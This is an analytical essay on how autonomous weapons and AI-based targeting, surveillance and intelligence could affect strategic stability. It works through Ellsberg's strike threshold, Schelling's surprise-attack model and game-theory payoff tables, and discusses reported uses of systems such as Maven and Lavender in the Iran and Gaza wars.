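# How autonomous weapons and AI-based intelligence, counterintelligence and surveillance could destabilise the balance of power

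## What strategic stability is, and which military AI systems affect it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence services use for tasks that people once thought only humans could do, such as recognising a missile launch in sensor data, following a truck across a desert or steering a drone to its target. Most current systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. States are adopting such software in weapons, surveillance and spying, and scholars of international security disagree about whether this makes war between states, especially nuclear war, more likely. There isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) judges that it is too early to assess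 the use of AI in nuclear forces empirically. The arguments are mostly deductive, and their vocabulary comes from the Cold War.

The balance of power is the distribution of military capability among states, together with each state's perception of it. Perception matters because a government acts on what it believes a rival can do. Horowitz builds on this idea in his account of strategic stability, in which two or more countries have a stable relationship when they perceive a stable balance, in intentions as well as capabilities, so that none of them feels pressed to start or escalate a war it would rather avoid. Countries in a stable relationship may still fight if one of them thinks its core interests leave no other choice.

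Others use the term differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a research institute in Washington, distinguishes a narrow sense (no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them), a broader one (no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states) and a very broad one (peaceful relations across a region or the world). It also criticises governments for often using the term without saying what they mean. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Horowitz's definition is the most useful for military AI, since much of that AI is in conventional forces and could start a conventional war first.

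### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer distinguish two kinds of instability, using definitions from a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress. A new weapon undermines arms-race stability if a rival is likely to respond with a deployment of its own, which then leads the first side to make a still larger one, in a cycle that lasts years. Crisis stability concerns decisions made within hours or days, and a weapon undermines it by giving leaders a reason to attack, and to do so before they have had time to collect reliable information and think.

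Arms-race instability and crisis instability can each produce the other. Altmann and Sauer cite the Cold War missile that carried several independently aimed warheads. It came out of an arms race, and it made crises more dangerous because one such missile could threaten several of the enemy's. Fear of a first strike then pushed both superpowers towards launching on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before the enemy's warheads arrived. In the other direction, worry about surprise attack drove the development of nuclear submarines. As the submarine shows, a new deployment may feed an arms race and still calm a crisis if it makes forces harder to destroy.

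The security dilemma underlies many arms races. When one state takes measures to protect itself, it makes another state less safe, and the other state responds. Suppose a country buys a thousand armed drones to guard its coast. Its neighbour across the strait can't tell what the drones are for, but knows they can reach its airfields. The neighbour buys drones too, and the first country ends up no safer than before.

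### First strikes and the routes to war

A first strike is an attack that opens a war or a nuclear exchange. The first strikes that matter most for stability are counterforce strikes, which aim to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive such an attack to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960) that the balance is stable only if neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back, regardless of whether they have equal numbers of weapons. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. By this reasoning, accurate weapons that can find and destroy missiles and bombers give their owner a reason to strike first, unlike weapons that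 can kill only civilians.

Preemptive and preventive attacks have different motives. A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, as Israel did when it bombed Egypt's airfields in June 1967. A state attacks preventively when it expects a shift in relative strength to make its rival more dangerous later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon in the years ahead. Writers often blur the two, and Horowitz uses both words for the same pressure to strike.

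Escalation can also be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In deliberate escalation, a government intends to raise the level of violence. For example, a government that is losing on the ground might order a nuclear strike to halt the enemy's advance. Inadvertent escalation follows from an act that someone ordered without foreseeing how the opponent would interpret it. A state might bomb a command centre to blind the enemy's air defences, but if the centre also controls nuclear missiles, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody ordered, such as an armed drone opening fire because its software mistook sun glint for a rocket flame.

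### The strike threshold

Two states that both prefer peace may still have reason to fear each other. Schelling illustrated this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave unharmed. Yet the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so. Either may then fire first, fearing that the other is about to fire in self-defence.

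Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) expressed the decision whether to strike first as a formula. A simplified version uses three quantities. A state loses nothing if peace holds, L1 if it strikes first, since even a successful attacker will suffer some retaliation, and L2, which is normally larger, if its rival strikes first. The third quantity, p, is the state's own estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike.

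If the state strikes, it loses L1. If it waits, it loses L2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × L2. Striking first therefore looks better when

p × L2 > L1, which is the same as p > L1 / L2.

The ratio L1/L2 is the strike threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". With losses of 60 and 100, the threshold is 0.6, so a government would have to think an attack more than 60% likely before striking looked sensible. If better targeting lets it destroy more of the rival's missiles on the ground, and its loss from striking first drops to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. A one-in-five suspicion is then enough, even though nobody's intentions have changed. Ellsberg worried that at a low threshold a strike could look rational on highly ambiguous signs of attack, which any warning system occasionally produces. If L1 equals L2, the threshold is 1, and a state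 gains nothing by striking even when it is certain that an attack is coming.

Under the formula, one side's improvement can also bring both sides closer to striking first. If state A acquires the better targeting, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2. State B knows this and has reason to raise p, its estimate of the probability that A will strike. B would also lose more of its forces in such a strike. If that raises B's L2 from 100 to 150, B's own threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though B has acquired nothing. A can work all this out, so its own p rises too. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put fixed, vulnerable American missiles in Europe. He reckoned that they would improve an American first strike and worsen the Soviet position after one, and so lower both thresholds. By contrast, submarines and mobile or hardened missiles protect the power to retaliate without adding much to the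 power to strike first.

Retellings of Schelling's burglar story tend to omit his result about how far the spiral runs. He modelled two rational players, each with a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both knew both chances. In this model, the players' fears of each other do not compound. If either chance is high enough by itself to justify a strike, both players attack; otherwise, both hold back. In his numerical example, a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace. Both players hold back if each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, but both attack if the chance is 80 per cent for one and 20 per cent for the other.

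Schelling found that fear compounds when it changes the odds of an attack without anyone clearly deciding to attack. A nervous burglar's shaking hand frightens the householder, whose own hand begins to shake. An imperfect warning system can create the same feedback even between calm governments. Every such system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. A government that grows more worried will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" when there has been none. Its rival is then in greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, so war becomes more likely even though both have behaved sensibly. This part of Schelling's analysis bears most directly on military AI, because warning is one of the jobs that armed forces might give to AI.

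The model assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. In a crisis, however, it may be losing a limited war or watching an ally collapse. If waiting means a loss of 20 even without an attack, the threshold in the first example falls from 60/100 to 40/80, or 0.5. The model also allows only two options, strike or wait, and leaves out telephone calls, partial alerts and the dispersal of forces. Its three quantities are guesses, and Ellsberg himself allowed for mistaken estimates, impulsive leaders and subordinates who act without orders. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, constructed games that are completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, and identified four general conditions that ensure this stability.

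Analysts have still found the comparison useful. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared the consequences of striking first with those of waiting to assess American and Soviet forces. But no one has observed the threshold at which a real government would strike first. Ellsberg thought his scheme was at most "a machine for asking useful questions", which fairly describes its use for military AI.

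### Military AI by function

AI is part of many systems, old and new, so sorting by function is a better guide to its effects than a list of weapons. The table lists four functions and the terms of the model that each could change. The entries are inferred from the model, not measured.

| Function | What the systems do | What they could move |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Select and engage targets after activation, alone or in swarms (many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate through shared software) | L1, by making a first strike cheaper or more effective; p, by adding false alarms and unexplained movements |
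| Surveillance and tracking | Combine data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors to find and follow forces | L1 for the state that does the tracking; L2 for the state that it tracks |
| Intelligence analysis and decision support | Sift data, flag signs of attack, and recommend assessments, targets or actions to a human | p, upwards or downwards |
| Espionage and counterintelligence | Steal a rival's secrets; detect, block and deceive its spies | p, and each side's beliefs about L1 and L2 |

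Surveillance is the most clearly linked to the threshold. If drones could track mobile missile launchers continuously, or sensors in straits could detect passing submarines, the country that owns those forces would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz presents this argument but doubts it, because hitting a launcher after it has moved is much harder than finding it.

Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms of small autonomous drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, they think the possibility of one would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. In the model, that means a higher p even where L1 has barely changed. They base their argument on Cold War lessons and the drones of their day. Both support a ban on autonomous weapons and are members of the International Committee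 for Robot Arms Control, so their paper is best read as a case for one side.

Analysis software could push p in either direction. Trinkunas and Lin expect that it may help leaders distinguish real signals from noise, but they also warn that decision aids can produce "hallucinations", outputs with no basis in fact. Much also depends on the person using the software. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a more sophisticated machine more. This tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence is called automation bias.

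Spying can either strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Trinkunas and Lin count penetrating a rival's networks among the possible sources of stability, because it can reveal the rival's intentions, but they also describe cyber operations that could cut nuclear forces off from their commanders. Decades earlier, Schelling argued that a state planning no surprise attack benefits if its enemy can see this for itself. Counterintelligence good enough to hide a state's weak points may therefore also hide its peaceful intentions, leaving its rival to guess how likely an attack is.

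### What counts as autonomous

A 2012 Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this covers weapons that navies have carried for decades. The American Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun mounted on ships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself when the crew sets it to do so, since a human might react too late.

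Altmann and Sauer call defensive weapons of this sort automatic. The guns are fixed to a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. They reserve "autonomous" for weapons that would operate for longer periods in open, changing surroundings, against vehicles, buildings or individuals, and might learn as they went. By that definition, they could write in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, although on a literal reading of the directive some already were. They acknowledge a large grey area, which includes defences that shoot back at the source of incoming fire, where people are likely to be.

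Loitering munitions are even harder to classify. These are drones with a built-in warhead that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. If an operator watches the video and approves the dive, the munition is in effect a slow guided missile. But Israel's Harpy, designed to attack air-defence radars, can home in on a radar's emissions without such approval. The directive's wording leaves open whether a human selected the target by choosing the area and the type of emitter, or the machine selected it by settling on a particular radar. The Harpy also shows that a weapon can be autonomous without advanced AI, using only a simple sensor and a fixed rule.

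Outsiders often can't tell whether a drone is remotely controlled or autonomous. The same aircraft may be able to operate either way, and Altmann and Sauer remark that switching could come down to a checkbox on a screen. Official descriptions don't help much. Britain's Ministry of Defence called its Taranis test aircraft "fully autonomous" while maintaining that humans would always control the use of weapons. A rival that can't inspect the software has to guess how much control humans have, and in a crisis it may assume the worst.

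Autonomy is a matter of degree, and depends on which tasks the machine performs, against what kinds of target, over how wide an area, for how long, and with how much chance for a human to step in. A drone that only navigates by itself raises few problems for strategic stability. The International Committee of the Red Cross concentrates on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, which narrows the question but leaves borderline cases. For example, a decision-support system that proposes targets to an officer, who approves each one after a few seconds' glance, falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but that distinction may be of little use to a state trying to work out whether an attack was intended.

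## Why armed forces adopt military AI, and whether that makes it inevitable

Officials, lawyers and company executives often claim that armed forces will adopt AI whatever its risks. If they are right, governments can only choose how to live with it, and campaigns to keep it out of certain weapons are wasted effort. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives its users a decisive military advantage.
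2. If one state forgoes it, its rivals will not.
3. No agreement can stop them.
4. Therefore every state that can adopt military AI will do so, up to the point of letting machines decide when to use lethal force.

### Who makes the argument

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, described the pressure that a less scrupulous rival would put on the United States. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he said that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would delegate authority to machines only in matters that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He thought authoritarian governments might go further, because autonomous weapons concentrate power in a few leaders' hands. Altmann and Sauer quote him as adding that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority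 to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. They present this as a forecast that lethal delegation will inexorably happen, but the words they quote are more tentative, and Work said in the same remarks that the Pentagon had not fully worked this out.

Later that year, Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned more bluntly that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots decide when to fire (Hurst, 2016, *Should US Unleash War Robots?*). Army leaders quickly replied that robots without human supervision would shoot civilians.

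The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect a more gradual process. Their 2013 Hoover Institution essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the advance of automation "frankly inevitable" because automation is spreading through technology in general, from self-driving cars to high-frequency trading. Faster military operations and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians also encourage it. Their earlier paper, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, predicted that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield in small steps. But they expect genuine autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future, limited to tasks that need its reaction speed. They also deny that the technology is beyond human control, and want legal standards to develop alongside it.

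In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, the historian Edward Geist (2016) argued that military competition in AI was well under way, because AI research had long had ties to defence. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest applications, because they do not select and engage targets. But he wanted AI researchers to start informal diplomacy that could prepare for future arms-control agreements so, despite the title, he did not think agreement was impossible.

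More recent advocates include people who sell or buy the systems. Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, the American software company behind the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting and command. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) quotes him describing a "have, have-not world", in which a system that cuts the time between detecting and destroying a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*, he justified it in October by pointing to a near-peer rival, evidently China, carrying out perhaps the largest military build-up in history. Some writers on ethics start from the same assumption. The summary of Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*,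 calls the integration of AI inevitable and discusses only what rules should accompany it.

### The pressures to adopt

The phrase "decisive advantage" covers at least six different pressures to adopt military AI. Some favour autonomous weapons, while others favour software that does not fire weapons.

Reaction speed is the best argument for removing the human. Naval guns such as the Phalanx already fire by themselves for this reason. Anderson and Waxman expect the same in air combat, because an aircraft that manoeuvres too fast for a human to control will need weapons that work at the same pace, especially against an enemy with similar automation. Altmann and Sauer add that an autonomous drone avoids the delay on a remote pilot's radio link, which can reach a few seconds, and can make turns that no pilot on board could endure. But this advantage lasts only while the other side is slower.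 Once both sides have automated, neither is ahead and both have less time to think.

Jamming is a separate reason to adopt autonomy. A remotely piloted drone depends on a link that an enemy can block or hack, and Anderson and Waxman foresaw that designers might respond by removing the link and leaving the machine to follow its own programming. Some Ukrainian attack drones carry a small processor with image-recognition software. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed and locks on, and the software steers the drone through the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often breaks the connection. These drones are not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, because a person has chosen the target, but similar software could also search for targets. Many of the public figures on how well this guidance works come from manufacturers and officials, who have an interest in its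 success.

Russian and Ukrainian forces also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, though the cable somewhat reduces the drone's range and agility. Autonomy is therefore an attractive response to jamming, but not the only one.

Armed forces that are short of personnel have a further reason to adopt AI, because automation lets fewer people do the same work. Anderson and Waxman noted in 2013 that one pilot could already operate several drones at once. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* claims that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises completed tasks that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. The article gives no source for the figure, and such tasks are easier in an exercise than in a war.

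Low unit cost attracts both poor and rich armies. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to inexpensive drones, which by one estimate account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth attributes the spread of cheap precision weapons partly to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. He wants a "high-low mix" of a few sophisticated weapons and masses of cheap ones, and TRT Haber reports that the proposed US military budget of $1.5 trillion includes $54 billion to $74 billion for drones and defences against them. The casualty estimate is evidence that cheap drones are effective, but human pilots fly most of them, so it is weak evidence for the value of AI. Autonomy starts to affect cost when an army has more drones than pilots. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated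 one way of handling this shortage of pilots with a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that made decisions collectively.

Sensors also produce more data than analysts can read, which is the main reason armed forces have adopted AI so far. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly. Ukraine has the same problem on a larger scale. Yuriy Myronenko, a former deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and helped to put targets on a map, as Arab News reported in September 2026. This is an official's account of his own side's system, but the task he describes only requires software to sort and flag footage, and a human can still decide what to attack.

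Finally, armed forces can reuse technology that civilian companies have already paid to develop. For example, Altmann and Sauer note that the price of lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars map their surroundings, fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Zampaglione and colleagues point out that familiar civilian designs also reduce the time and cost of training. However, reuse makes armed forces dependent on the companies that supply the technology. Maven runs partly on Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Shortly before the Iran war began on 28 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An unnamed source in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon relied on the software so heavily that the government might use its legal powers to keep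 it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

### Targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran provide the most prominent evidence of AI in targeting. In both, much of what the public knows about how AI was used comes from unnamed sources.

Israel has reportedly used several machine-learning systems in Gaza to propose targets and plan strikes. Arab News lists four: Habsora ("the Gospel"), Lavender, Fire Factory and Where's Daddy. They draw on surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases. Before the military had this software, its analysts reportedly identified around 50 targets each year, but with it they could identify up to 100 in a single day. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender generated vast target lists, which people sometimes checked only briefly, and Republic World repeats a claim that 10 per cent of its identifications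 were false. The Israeli military disputed +972's account and described its systems as tools that help analysts to cross-check intelligence. Israel's use of AI in targeting is well established, but accounts of how much its officers relied on the output, and how often it was wrong, still rest on testimony.

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, confirmed to Bloomberg that the command was using "a variety of AI tools" in its Iran operations to screen incoming data, so that human analysts could concentrate on analysis and verification. He would not name the tools (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, has said that the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

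The evidence for the role of particular products comes from anonymous sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson that Maven was among the tools used and that Claude had become central to the campaign. Two people told the *Washington Post*, according to A News, that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The central claim is credible because several well-informed people gave broadly matching accounts to two news organisations, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

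US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. It is unclear how much of this the software made possible, because the pace of a bombing campaign also depends on how many aircraft, missiles and bombs are available. Newsmax says only that one can assume Maven played a central role, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

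It is even less clear that the speed was decisive. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) found no conclusive outcome in sight in late November, almost nine months after the war began. Iran was still striking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said the systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible. They do not assess whether hitting more targets faster leads to victory, and he thought leaders had confused the two.

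A single war can't refute the first premise. The United States might have done worse without AI, and Iran was a much weaker opponent than China would be. But the war does show that a government can have a large advantage in finding and striking targets and still not get the political result it wants. In Ukraine, where both sides use AI to process data and select targets, each side's gains partly cancel the other's. The evidence so far supports a narrower premise, that AI makes certain military tasks much faster or cheaper and that armies that fall behind in those tasks have reason to worry.

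Supporters also expect AI to spare civilians by making force more precise, which would be a moral reason to adopt it. Anderson and Waxman consider this possible in some settings, but there is little early evidence for it. Shabibi (2026) examined the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the US military introduced AI, although the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

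The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the deadliest case from Iran, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

### What rivals will do

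The claim that rivals will not hold back is partly a prediction about incentives, and game theory can make it more exact. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) analyses a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Its starting table also fits two states, A and B, that must each decide whether to deploy weapons that choose their own targets. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. Only the ranking of the numbers matters at this stage.

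| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by deploying, so it deploys. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by deploying, so it still deploys. B reasons the same way, so both deploy and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but the result is worse for both than mutual restraint. If military AI has this structure, the second premise holds even between states that would both prefer a world without the weapons.

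The table leaves out the risks that autonomous weapons pose to the states that deploy them. A weapon might attack its own side's troops, or fire on a rival's forces in a crisis and start a war that nobody wanted. If these risks reduce a state's payoff by 1.5 whenever it deploys, the result is a different game.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A deploys** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

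If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2.5). If B deploys, A still does better by deploying (0.5 rather than 0). This is a coordination game, in which each state wants to match the other. If both hold back or both deploy, neither has a reason to change on its own, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will deploy. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − q) to A on average, and deploying is worth 2.5(1 − q) + 0.5q. Holding back is better as long as q is below 0.5. More generally, if the risks of deployment cost c, then A should hold back when

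q < c − 1.

If c is below 1, A should deploy however low q is, and the game is the original prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, the weapons are so dangerous to their owner that A should hold back even if B is certain to deploy. Between these values, it is a coordination game. At c = 1.2, A needs to be more than 80% confident that B will hold back, while at c = 1.8 just over 20% is enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change their own table for somewhat different reasons. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance. Racing alone is then worth as much as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice. For this to be a true coordination game, deploying alone would have to be worse than mutual restraint, which is plausible for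 weapons that might misfire in a crisis.

No one has measured these payoffs for a real government, but the model suggests that different systems create different games. Software that sorts drone footage poses little direct danger to the army that uses it, so c is small and rivals will probably adopt it whatever the other side does. An armed swarm operating near a nuclear-armed rival is much riskier for its owner. The risk may also be higher when both sides deploy, because their weapons could interact in ways that neither predicted. In that case, a state might want the weapons only if its rival lacks them.

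In practice, a government acts on the drawbacks it believes it faces. Leaders who overrate the reliability of their weapons will act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders will count harm to foreign civilians only if they care about it or expect it to hurt them politically. Since outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone is autonomous, a state may have little basis for its estimate of q.

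Some evidence suggests that others step in when one party refuses. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir later took over as the main contractor. Google has since dropped its policy against weapons work, and in 2026 the Pentagon named it, along with OpenAI and xAI, as a possible replacement for Anthropic. However, companies face a different choice from states, because these companies were competing for the same customer and none had to fear that its own product would draw it into a war.

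Countries also learn what works from their rivals' wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that conflicts involving smaller powers are likely to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities and helping to spread them. They base this on case studies and a literature review, and warn against assuming that the effect is large.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

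Repeated forecasts that B is bound to deploy can raise q, the probability A's officials assign to B deploying. In the coordination game, q may then pass the point at which deploying becomes A's better choice. B sees A deploy and does the same. The forecasts seem correct, even though both states would have held back if each had expected the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma the forecasts make no difference, because both sides deploy anyway.

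Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy in the case of AGI. A state that races may convince its opponent that it must race too to protect itself. Racing also makes the opponent more likely to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. The argument also applies to weapons, but so far it has not been shown to describe a real case. Showing that would require evidence that a government adopted a system because of such forecasts and would not have done so otherwise.

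Anderson and Waxman anticipated a related complaint and insisted that their prediction was not "a veiled threat in the guise of a prediction". They also thought it a dangerous mistake to believe that American restraint could have stopped the technology from spreading, because other countries were already working on it and civilian uses were driving its development. This argument is strong for automation in general, but weaker for particular uses that have no civilian equivalent, such as swarms that attack without human approval.

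### Adoption without delegation

Every army could adopt AI without letting machines decide whom to kill. The Iran war involved heavy use of AI, but Cooper maintained that people made each final decision to fire. Most of the pressures described above, including too much data, too few staff and cheap civilian technology, are reasons to buy analysis software. Only the need to react quickly and the risk of jamming push armies directly towards taking the human out of an attack, and they do so most strongly in limited settings. Anderson and Waxman expected autonomy to appear first where machines fight machines, as in missile defence, or where there are few civilians, as in attacks on submarines.

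However, armed forces that adopt AI can end up delegating decisions to it. Anderson and Waxman imagine an armed scouting robot that accompanies infantry through a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. In a later version the robot fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Eventually it fires by itself, and asks for permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. Each version differs only slightly from the last, so an army could reach full delegation without ever clearly deciding to. The reports about Lavender suggest another route, in which a human formally approves every target but checks so little that the approval means almost nothing.

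The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about fully autonomous weapons. The company supported lethal military operations but refused to allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought unsafe until the technology became reliable. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use AI for any lawful purpose, as cash.ch's *Hegseth* reports. Its position shows that it wanted to keep the option of autonomous weapons open, but not that it had decided to use Anthropic's model in them.

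### Reliability and slow institutions

Commanders have their own reasons to resist weapons they cannot predict. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces an incentive to keep people in control as a fail-safe. Work told Breaking Defense (2017) that the Pentagon had never had enough AI systems in one network to see how they would interact. He recommended operational testing to establish that the machines would do what their users expected "reliably and repeatedly", and he defended the cautious procedures that the Pentagon's critics often ridicule.

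This preference for reliability does slow adoption, but war can weaken it. Kempkey and colleagues think time pressure and scarce resources may favour hasty deployment, especially if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. They consider this plausible but highly conditional, because armed forces also value predictable systems. Hegseth's plans show both tendencies. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that under Project Agincourt, a year-long effort to prepare for the new command, the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat is the most realistic test, but failures there do the most damage.

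A less scrupulous army may not need much testing. Anderson and Waxman point out that it is easy to build an autonomous weapon that breaks the laws of war, such as one that shoots at the source of any gunfire regardless of who is nearby, and much harder to build a lawful one for a crowded city. They expect someone to build the unlawful kind. Because of its speed, even states that would never field such a weapon might then want more autonomous defences.

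Large organisations also take time to change. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones quickly, faced "immense technological and personnel challenges", according to the summary of Bajak (2023), *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Maven began in 2017, and according to the *Washington Post*'s sources, US forces first used it together with Claude in a large-scale war nine years later, in the Iran campaign. Hegseth complains that the pace of war is changing faster than the process that supports it, and has claimed that the Pentagon had no programme for one-way attack drones when he took office in January 2025.

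Claims that military AI is inevitable usually include no date, so delay does not refute them, but it does affect the strategic risks. An army that takes ten years to introduce a weapon has more time to find its faults than one that takes ten months, and governments have more time to negotiate. Hegseth's reforms aim to speed up adoption by moving money and purchasing decisions closer to front-line units.

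### The claim that no agreement can hold

The third premise is that governments cannot escape this competition by treaty. Anderson and Waxman give several reasons to doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. The states most likely to develop the weapons have the least interest in giving them up. Because autonomy arrives in small steps, negotiators will struggle to define what they are banning. Civilian and military systems share much of their technology, and a state that complies has to worry that others will cheat. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, concede that inspections would be difficult, since an owner could switch a weapon's software back within minutes of an inspector leaving.

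In terms of the payoff tables, an agreement could work by penalising deployment, which raises c, or by giving each state better evidence of the other's restraint, which lowers q. The third premise is, in effect, that no agreement could do either well enough to change what states choose.

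## Arms races, the spread of autonomy and shifts in power

A payoff table in which two states each choose once leaves out that real governments choose again with every budget, that other states copy them, and that their relative strength changes over time. Military AI could therefore upset the balance of power slowly, as autonomous weapons spread and rivals arm against each other, or suddenly, if a state that expects to fall behind attacks while it is still strong.

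### Why autonomy could spread easily

Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that autonomous weapons would spread more easily than earlier weapons of similar importance. A drone's sensors and warhead largely determine what it can do, but moving from remote control to autonomy mostly requires changes to software. They thought a programmer could already make a remotely controlled combat drone fire whenever a simple algorithm recognised a pattern.

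A state that leads in autonomy is unlikely to keep its lead for long, because software costs almost nothing to copy and hackers can steal it over a network. Much of the relevant research takes place in universities and companies, where competition lowers prices and shortens development times. States can also buy drones of every size on a worldwide market.

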